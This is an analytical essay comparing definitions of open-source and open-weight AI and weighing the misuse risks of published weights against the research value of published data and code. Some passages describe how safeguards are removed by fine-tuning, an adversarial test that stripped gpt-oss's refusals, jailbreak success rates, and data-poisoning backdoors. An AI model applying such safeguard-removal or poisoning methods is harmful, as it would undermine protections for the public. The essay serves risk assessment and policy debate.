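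The ministers define an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. They refer readers to two lists of recognised licences, one from the Initiative and one from the Free Software Foundation's GNU project, so the Initiative is not the only body that can approve a licence. A new licence that allowed all four without restrictions would seem to qualify even before it appeared on either list. That avoids the problem Mitchell found in the Initiative's own definition, under which a model is not open source AI until the Initiative has approved its terms.

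### How much data an "Open Source AI" must include

The ministers were stricter than the Initiative about training data. A developer who wants the Open Source AI label may withhold data only if sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and must then provide information about what is missing. This exception would probably cover patients' records. Mistral keeps its data private because the data gives it a competitive advantage, and that reason would not qualify even if the company published its training code and described the data in full.

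The Initiative summarises the rule in the same way, but the text itself is less clear. The sentence defining Open Source AI lists the weights, both kinds of code "and possibly full training data". On its own, "possibly" makes the data optional. RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, read it that way in its commentary *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, writing that such a model may or may not include its data. But the next sentence allows exceptions only where sharing is impossible, and an optional requirement would need no exceptions. The Initiative's stricter reading is therefore more plausible, and its staff also helped write the text.

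A second slip is in the glossary, where the text reads that the information about training data "must should include" a list of items. The items are much the same as those in the Initiative's own definition. The negotiators apparently replaced one verb with the other and forgot to delete the original. The intended verb matters because "should" would make the most detailed part of the vocabulary advice rather than a requirement.

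The exception also has a weakness that redrafting these sentences would not fix, because a developer can make sharing data legally impossible by signing a contract. If a company buys a collection of news articles and agrees never to pass them on, it cannot lawfully publish them, and nothing in the text distinguishes that promise from a patient's right to privacy. "Technically impossible" is also undefined. RedMonk mentions the impractical size of training datasets as one of the usual arguments against publishing them, but a dataset that is expensive to host can still be shared.

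### Two senses of one word

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, three months before the ministers met. It defines open-weight models as those "whose weights are publicly available", with no condition about licences. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the term in the same sense and named Llama, Mixtral and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as examples. According to both editions, an open-weight model may be open source but need not be.

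The 2026 report sets out seven levels of access. In the top four, which people often call closed, the developer keeps the weights. The remaining three are:

- weights that anyone can download, with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples;
- weights, data and code that anyone can download, but with restrictions on use, as with BLOOM;
- weights, data and code that anyone can download without restrictions on use.

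Bengio and colleagues discuss all three levels under the heading of open-weight models. The licence separates the last two levels from each other but plays no part in the first, which is why Llama 4 appears beside DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 has the MIT licence, a short open source licence that permits almost anything. The G7 ministers would call DeepSeek R1 Open Weights AI and Llama 4 only Weights Available AI.

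*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced models, uses "open-weight" for models that people can download and "freely" modify and fine-tune. "Freely" could mean with legal permission or merely without technical obstacles. If it means with legal permission, some models with restrictive licences would not count as open-weight.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) is stricter about components. It requires the complete weights, a full account of the architecture, enough code to run the model on any input, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered fragments. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would produce nonsense. The paper also calls for users to have access to the probability of every possible next fragment, because scientists who study models need more than the one fragment the software picks. It sets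 no conditions on the licence.

*What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, from the newsletter AI Central, treats open-weight as a category between closed and open source. It includes Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss but excludes Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, because Olmo comes with its data and training code. Bengio and colleagues, however, count fully open models as open-weight too.

Most of these differences are harmless, but the one about licences can change whether a statement about open-weight models is true. No developer can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, whether it is Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1, because that depends on who has the files. But the statement that any company may build a product on an open-weight model is true only in the narrower sense of the term. A reader who takes a claim about risk from one document and a claim about commercial freedom from another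 may wrongly think that both describe the same models.

Seger and colleagues were right that a licence has little bearing on what a malicious person can do with a file, so people who study misuse need a word that covers every downloadable model. A business choosing a model needs to know what the licence allows, so the ministers' labels suit it better. But the ministers provide no collective term for their four labels. In their introduction, they refer to the economic benefits of "open-weight AI models", in lower case, without explaining what licence such a model needs. They also concede that the meaning of "Open-Weight" is contested.

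Leaked weights are hard to classify under either sense. After the first Llama leaked, people could download it without Meta's permission. Seger and colleagues observed that such a leak can in practice give the public the same access as a release. Bengio and colleagues discuss theft separately and limit their account of open-weight models to those that developers release on purpose. None of the G7 labels would fit a leaked model either, since each describes an AI released under a licence.

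### Eight models under both schemes

All eight models in the table below are open-weight in the broad sense. The fourth column shows which of the levels in the 2026 Safety Report each model fits. Bengio and colleagues placed Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and BLOOM themselves, and the other placements follow from their descriptions of the levels.

| Model and developer | Training data and code | Licence for the weights | Level in the Safety Report | G7 label |
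|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Neither, apart from fine-tuning scripts | Meta's own, with limits on uses and on very large companies | Weights | Weights Available AI |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Neither | Google's own, with a list of prohibited uses | Weights | Weights Available AI |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Neither | MIT with an added condition for very large businesses | Weights | Probably Weights Available AI |
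| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Neither | Apache 2.0 | Weights | Open Weights AI |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Some training code, no full pipeline | MIT | Weights | Open Weights AI |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Both, for parts of the family | Nvidia's own licences, which vary by version | Depends on the version | Weights Available AI where the licence restricts use |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | Both | A responsible AI licence, with a list of prohibited uses | Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Weights Available AI |
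| Olmo (Ai2) | Both | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data and code, without restrictions | Open Source AI with Open Data |

Bengio and colleagues rank BLOOM as more open than DeepSeek R1 because BigScience published far more than the weights. The ministers' labels rank it as less open because its licence forbids some uses. A single ranking can't express both facts. Following the ministers' minimum rule, which is to state which components are available and on what terms, would describe BLOOM better than any of their labels. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades 17 components, would also record the difference, but it is much harder to remember.

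Kimi K2 is a borderline case. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released it under the MIT licence with an added paragraph that requires companies to display the model's name if their products have more than 100 million monthly users or earn more than 20 million dollars a month. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, calls the result "janky". The paragraph imposes a duty on some users because of their size, and the 1998 definition forbids discrimination against any group, though one could argue that the paragraph only asks for credit, as open source licences often do. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) also lists that release among those whose licences do not match the open source definition.

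A label should apply to a particular version of a model rather than to a model family. Nvidia, for example, has published training data and methods for some Nemotron models but not for others, and has changed its licence terms over time. If one of those licences imposed no real restriction but appeared on neither list of recognised licences, it would still count as open source under the ministers' definition, but someone who only checked the Initiative's list would not count it.

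Several smaller models share the DeepSeek R1 name. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. The ones built on Llama remain subject to Meta's licence, so a company that reads that R1 is Open Weights AI and then downloads one of them gets a Weights Available model.

Even Olmo, the clearest case of full openness, may not qualify for the top label, because the ministers ask for the full training data under an open source licence. Ai2 can license the collection it put together, but much of that collection is text from web pages whose copyright Ai2 does not own. If the ministers meant that every document must carry an open licence, few large language models could qualify.

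### How many models fit each label

In the week the ministers published the labels, RedMonk applied them to a larger group of 68 models, most of which it had recently surveyed for other purposes. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI (under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative) and 20 as Weights Available AI (under other licences). None qualified for either of the two open source labels.

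Three developers came closer than the rest. IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods but not the code. Meta released scripts for fine-tuning Llama but not the code that trained it. RedMonk thought DeepSeek had arguably gone furthest, by publishing code for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good answers) and distillation (in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output). But DeepSeek did not publish its full training pipeline, and a partial release does not count under the G7 labels.

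The zero partly reflects how RedMonk chose its sample. RedMonk calls the sample representative, but it tracks models that compete with the leading ones. It left out Olmo and Pythia, which come with their weights, data and code, because it considered them not particularly competitive. The count therefore supports the claim that no leading model was open source AI in mid-2026, but it can't show how common open source AI is among all published models. The even split also depends on which models RedMonk chose to track, and on counting each model once regardless of how many people use it.

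RedMonk concludes that the ministers have in effect retired the term "open source AI" by giving it a definition that no major model meets. It expects "open weights" to become the usual name by default, and welcomes this because developers could then benefit from the good reputation of the word "open" without diluting what "open source" means for software.

RedMonk's own figures weaken that conclusion. Half of the 40 models also fail the test for Open Weights AI, and "Weights Available" is a much less attractive name to advertise. The developers of those models have the same reason to call them "open weights" that Meta had to call Llama "open source". They would also have a better excuse, because the description would be correct in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

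## Why misuse risk follows the weights

The difference between Llama 4's licence and DeepSeek R1's hardly matters to someone planning a crime. They can download either model, run it on their own machines and do as they like with it, and neither company will know. Many people who study misuse therefore worry more about published weights than about published data or code. Their argument runs:

1. A model's weights contain its capabilities.
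2. Producing the weights is expensive, but running or fine-tuning them is cheap.
3. Developers can monitor users, ban accounts and filter requests only while they host the model.
4. Nobody can recall weights once the public has them.
5. A licence does not stop people who are already willing to break the law.

If all of this is true, published weights give a malicious person more than published data or code would, and the developer can never take it back. The argument covers deliberate misuse only. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, left out the danger of humans losing control of AI systems, because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. (They work for Concordia AI, an organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.)

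### What training costs and what running costs

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. The weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so anyone who copies them benefits from all three. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, RAND concluded that a malicious person with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Tools such as a web browser or a program that lets the model retry failed steps can improve its results beyond what the weights alone allow, but these tools are easy to get.

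OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which Nvidia makes for AI. A single chip would have needed about 240 years, and a thousand chips working together almost three months. But the finished weights take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth as many hours to train and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory to run.

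If an H100 rents for an assumed two dollars an hour, the training run cost about 4.2 million dollars, while using the resulting model costs two dollars an hour. A government or a rich criminal group could afford the training run. But the 4.2 million dollars leaves out staff, failed experiments, and collecting and cleaning the data, and for many malicious groups the lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that even an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The leading models cost so much more to train that the price alone would stop almost everyone.

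### What a developer gives up by publishing

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, account bans and separate filtering programs depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them to every user once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch it off.

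People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into the model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove such safeguards are already in circulation. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model from June 2026, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them.

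The developer also can't see how people use the model once they run it themselves. A host that discovers a fraud campaign on its service can trace the accounts behind it and learn from the attempt, but Tse and colleagues note that a developer of open weights can do neither. Nor can the developer ensure that generated images and text carry a hidden mark of their origin, because people who run the model themselves can leave the mark out.

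Some of this control passes to other companies. Many people who use a large open-weight model rent access from a cloud service, which could monitor them as closely as OpenAI monitors its customers. But a malicious user can look for a service that doesn't monitor, or run the model privately.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face could remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues think would significantly hinder casual misuse, but a determined person could still find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can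 release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. A developer who is unsure about a model's dangers therefore loses less by waiting than by publishing too early.

Seger and colleagues' point that licences don't deter serious criminals applies to some laws too. In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic argued that such a ban would do nothing about attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Licences and laws do affect companies that work with a model, such as those that host it or sell products built on it. That makes misuse less convenient, but it doesn't affect anyone with a private copy.

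The clearest harm so far is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making it. The people responsible are already committing a serious crime, so a licence won't deter them, and the models' developers can't shut down the copies.

### Publishing one component at a time

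Suppose a closed model could give real help with a cyberattack, and its developer publishes just one of the model's components.

If the developer publishes only the code, a malicious person has an untrained model and still has to collect and clean trillions of words and pay for the training. Seger and colleagues note that good code would help the few organisations that can afford this by saving them some of the work of finding the right settings and preparing the data.

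That help can be substantial. A RAND report on algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, three years of better methods would cut the computing power needed by a factor of more than 20. A government with its own data centres could gain more from a leading company's training code than from a model that would be out of date in a year, though a small criminal group would gain almost nothing from the code.

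If the developer publishes only the data, a malicious person can search it for dangerous documents, but most of the text comes from the public internet, and an ordinary search engine already finds much of it. Specialist collections are an exception, because assembling them can take expertise. Wallace and colleagues believed this was true of some of their biology data, which they thought a novice could not have put together, so publishing such a collection could save an attacker real work. But to get more out of it than a reader would, the attacker needs a model to train on it, which in practice means using weights that someone else has published.

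If a developer publishes only a model's weights, someone who downloads them still needs code to run the model, but Seger and colleagues point out that this code doesn't have to match the developer's own. Once the model is running, that person can use it to answer questions and help carry out an attack the same day, without knowing how the developer made it.

Ai2 publishes everything for its Olmo models, including the weights, training data and code. Withholding the training data would barely have hindered people who wanted to misuse Olmo. Withholding the weights would have stopped most of them, but a well-funded group could still have used the data and code to train the model again. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, that might take a few million dollars in chip time, and the price falls as methods improve. The claim that weights decide who can misuse a model is therefore stronger for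 expensive models than for small or old ones.

### Who can run the largest models

"Cheap to run" doesn't describe every open-weight model. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, the company stores the weights of Kimi K3 in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each one:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The real files are slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Lambda, a cloud company that runs the model. Part of the difference comes from extra numbers that the format needs to set the scale of each group of weights. Including these, OpenAI, which used the same format for most of gpt-oss, counts 4.25 bits per weight rather than 4, which brings the estimate to 1.49 terabytes. The rest of the difference probably comes from a small share of parameters that Moonshot stores more precisely.

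According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. But the next fragment may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. Storing them would take 20 chips of the size that holds gpt-oss-120b, leaving little room for the calculation itself. Lambda uses 16 larger chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 to run the model efficiently.

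Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. The memory figures support this conclusion, since a gaming computer doesn't have enough memory to run Kimi K3.

"Well-resourced" can include groups that don't own a data centre, though, because they can rent part of one for as long as an attack takes. Vast.ai, a company that rents out chips, estimates in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can run the model, and it offers such servers on demand. Running costs can also be low. AISI tested models on long simulated attacks and estimated that one full run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models Claude Opus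 4.5 and 4.6.

Size also offers only temporary protection. *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, an individual who can't run Kimi K3 today will be able to run something about as capable in the second half of 2027.

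### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Other developers had usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that this only measures the published version, which a determined attacker will change. So they changed gpt-oss-120b themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods.

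They first produced a version that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible, once in biology and once in cybersecurity. For comparison, they chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The choice of o3 matters because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the danger level the company calls "High". In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

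In biology, the altered model scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

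In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's score on professional hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, leaving it below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints from the researchers. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

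The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities people could already get from open-weight models, but would not advance them significantly. OpenAI cited the results in its decision to publish.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead in dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and an attacker could also fine-tune the others. The absolute results are less certain, because most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, the training sets were small, and a more inventive attacker might have given the model better tools. OpenAI was also testing a model that it wanted to release, though SecureBio took part and outside experts commented on the method.

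The study's biggest limitation is its date. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss was released, OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. Their reassuring result applies to gpt-oss in 2025 and is weak evidence about Kimi K3, though their method is still useful.

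### How far open-weight models lag behind

How soon the public can download a given capability depends on the gap between closed and open-weight models. Recent estimates put it at a matter of months:

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
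| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure is an average since January 2026. Epoch AI adds that the scores differed by about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a four-month gap makes a noticeable difference in quality.

AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The models also had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Because the two organisations use different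 tests, the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown again since July.

These results also don't predict when open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that AISI says brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Uren (2026) draws a bleaker conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But "moot" is too strong if restricting a closed model gives defenders half a year to repair the most important systems.

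### Marginal risk

A common objection is that a new release does little harm, however capable the model is, if criminals can already get the same help from a closed model, another open model or a textbook. The relevant quantity is then the marginal risk of releasing model m, which is R(A ∪ {m}) − R(A), where R(A) is the risk of serious misuse when malicious people have the set of tools A.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea of marginal risk to a policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. It also summarises a paper that reviewed studies of the risks and found the evidence lacking in many cases. That criticism was fair for claims that showed only that a model could produce dangerous information. Newer tests are harder to dismiss. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight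 model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about 1,000 dollars each, before users received the fixes. This result still measures capability rather than marginal risk, because Epoch AI's summary doesn't report whether a criminal could have got the same help from a closed model.

The concept is sound, but one problem is that small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose ten developers in turn release models that each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the chance by five points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk.

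The risk a release adds also depends on who publishes first. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the second release adds almost no risk because an equally dangerous model is already available. Each company can then excuse its own release by predicting the other's. If both reason this way, both publish, and neither accepts responsibility for the increased risk.

The choice of baseline also matters, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as often difficult to establish. A closed model whose host monitors its users is less useful to a criminal than an equally capable model on the criminal's own computer. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what people might get by tricking the real o3. This comparison favors gpt-oss because it assumes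 that o3's safeguards always fail. The study's main conclusion still holds, since o3 was below the High level even without refusals. A similar comparison with a closed model above that level wouldn't be reassuring. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, called marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify.

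### Theft and misuse of closed models

Private weights can still be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft, but they cite research suggesting that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, such as intelligence agencies. Stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones, because closed models are more capable on average and their developers have not prepared them for release.

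This is a good reason for companies to protect their weights better. It isn't a good reason to think that publishing them is harmless, because theft would be dangerous precisely for the reasons in the argument above: the thief could run the model cheaply and privately, and the company couldn't get it back. There is also a difference in how many people gain access. An intelligence agency that steals a model has every reason to keep it to itself, whereas a release reaches everyone at once. (The first Llama is the obvious exception, since the person who leaked it shared it with the world.)

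People also misuse closed models without stealing anything. The *Second Key Update* reports that attackers given ten attempts can bypass a leading model's safeguards about half the time. Casper and colleagues mention studies in which researchers weakened closed models' safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services. But each attempt passes through the company's computers, where staff may notice it, close the account and fix the weakness for everyone. A closed model's protection comes largely from this chance to respond, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

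### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply on 27 July. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from open models.

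The signatories and Anthropic agree on more than the publicity suggested. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Neither side disputes that a developer can't take weights back, but they disagree about whether the safety benefits of releasing them make up for that.

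One dispute is whether wide access to models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to threats. Anthropic thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. It fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case. Zhang has similar doubts about cybersecurity, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

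The signatories are right that defenders need capable models, but that doesn't mean the models must be open. AISI's idea of preparation time depends on defenders using closed models first. Open weights matter most to defenders who can't get access to closed models or can't send confidential data to another company. Tse and colleagues use this point to argue for openness, and add that openness reduces dependence on a few providers. The case for open weights is much weaker in biology, because the slow part of the defence is making and distributing vaccines, and a downloaded model does little to speed that up.

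The signatories also suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because many researchers can examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Anthropic rejects the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, which is slightly unfair because the signatories wrote "may". Open weights do help safety research. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety work, and Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time.

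The signatories' comparison with open source software is less convincing. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, its developers publish a fix, and the old version mainly endangers the people who keep using it. If an open-weight model turns out to help with attacks, its developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one and the rest of the public will bear the risk. Outside scrutiny can improve the next model and protect honest users of the current one, but it can't make the copies attackers already have any safer.

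The signatories' remaining argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Anthropic doesn't address this argument in its reply. It proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the results should be used to judge whether open models are riskier.

Testing is a better guide to the decision than either side's predictions, but it may not give a clear answer. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. The developer of a closed model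 can release it despite such doubts, watch how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, so Tse and colleagues recommend that signs of danger trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than for a closed one.

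## What published data and code add to safety analysis

The case for focusing on weights is about misuse, because anyone who has them can run, alter and keep the model. But outsiders who want to check a model often need its training data or code. *Beyond the Binary* similarly treats weights as the key to repurposing a model, and code and data as what people need to reproduce it. If Meta published Llama 4's training data, researchers could answer questions they can now only guess at, while criminals would gain very little.

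### What outsiders can't learn from weights

Published training data lets researchers check whether a model was trained on the answers to its tests. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and use similar tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published data behind Ai2's Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample of the pre-training data and everything from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. One dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported results. Ai2 has since fixed the mistake.

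Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. No standard method for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of these examples, because most of the methods look for matching text. When they fine-tuned models on a realistic share of reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, scores on MuSR's other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

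Someone who has only the weights can check whether a model recites a test question word for word, but that probably won't reveal reworded copies in the training data. Qwen and Llama may have the same problem as Olmo, or a worse one. Outsiders found Olmo's problem only because Ai2 let them inspect its training data.

If a model answers questions about dangerous pathogens badly, testers can't tell from its answers whether the developer removed the relevant text from the training data or the model learned little from it. Developers' accounts don't help much. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting data for safety, and only IBM's Granite had a section on it. The developers of the other four may have filtered their data without saying so.

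Tampering with training data is harder still to detect. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Testers are unlikely to find the right prompt by chance. If the data is published, they can search it for malicious documents, although 250 are easy to miss among hundreds of millions. Searching the data also won't reveal a hidden behaviour added later, and anyone who modifies and redistributes an open-weight model can add one.

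Outsiders also have to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could prove this, or prove that a developer left out certain data, without revealing the data. These methods currently need far too much computing power for a large model.

### How Olmo learns and forgets facts

*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) argues that people can't fully study a model without its data and code, and gives an experiment on Olmo as its example. The description matches *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), which examined how a model learns a fact during its original training.

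The researchers used GPT-4 to write passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that Ai2's Olmo model could not have seen them before. They took copies of Olmo that Ai2 had saved partway through training, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). They then resumed training each copy as Ai2 had, on the same data, but added the invented passages. Some runs repeated a passage ten times word for word, some repeated it in paraphrase, and others included it only once. As training continued, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences.

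The probability jumped soon after the model was trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. Identical repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, so the two ended up at a similar level. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo learned more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version, but copies from late in training learned no more per exposure than early ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at obscure facts because they forget them between one mention and the next.

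The researchers chose Olmo because Ai2 had published copies of the model saved during training, the exact order of the training data, and the internal state of the program that adjusts the weights. With only the finished model, they could have fine-tuned it on facts about Mars, but they would have learned about fine-tuning rather than the original training. The saved copies mattered as much as the data because, without them, the team would have had to repeat much of the training first.

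The result may be useful for safety, because if models forget what they rarely see, a filter that misses a few dangerous documents might still work. This is speculative, since the largest model in the study was small by current standards and the finding about 250 malicious documents is evidence against it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filtering.

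### Marcus's list

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists things that people can't do with a weights-only release. Most of the list is right:

| What Marcus says outsiders can't do | Is this correct? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model without its Reddit data, or without common-law material | Yes. They would need the data, the training code and the money to train again. |
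| Apply the company's training process to their own data | Yes, but they would need only the training code. |
| Look for bias in the training data | Yes, though they can test the model's answers for bias. |
| See what the data contains about bioweapons | Yes, though they can test what the model knows. |
| Tell how much the model repeats and how much it generalises | Mostly. They can catch some copying but can't show that an answer is new. |
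| Check whether benchmark answers were in the data | Mostly, for the same reason. |
| Measure how much of the data is copyrighted | Yes. They may catch the model reciting a particular book, but can't work out the total. |
| Freely modify the model | No, if taken literally. |

Marcus also says that developers can't share the results of these experiments, which follows from their not being able to run them.

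The last row matters most for safety. Someone who has a model's weights can change every one of them. Marcus concedes that people can "posttrain" an open-weight model, but he understates how much they can change when he compares this to icing a cake whose ingredients are already fixed. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list cutting parts out of a model, merging it with another and editing particular facts. Whether people may legally make these changes depends on the licence.

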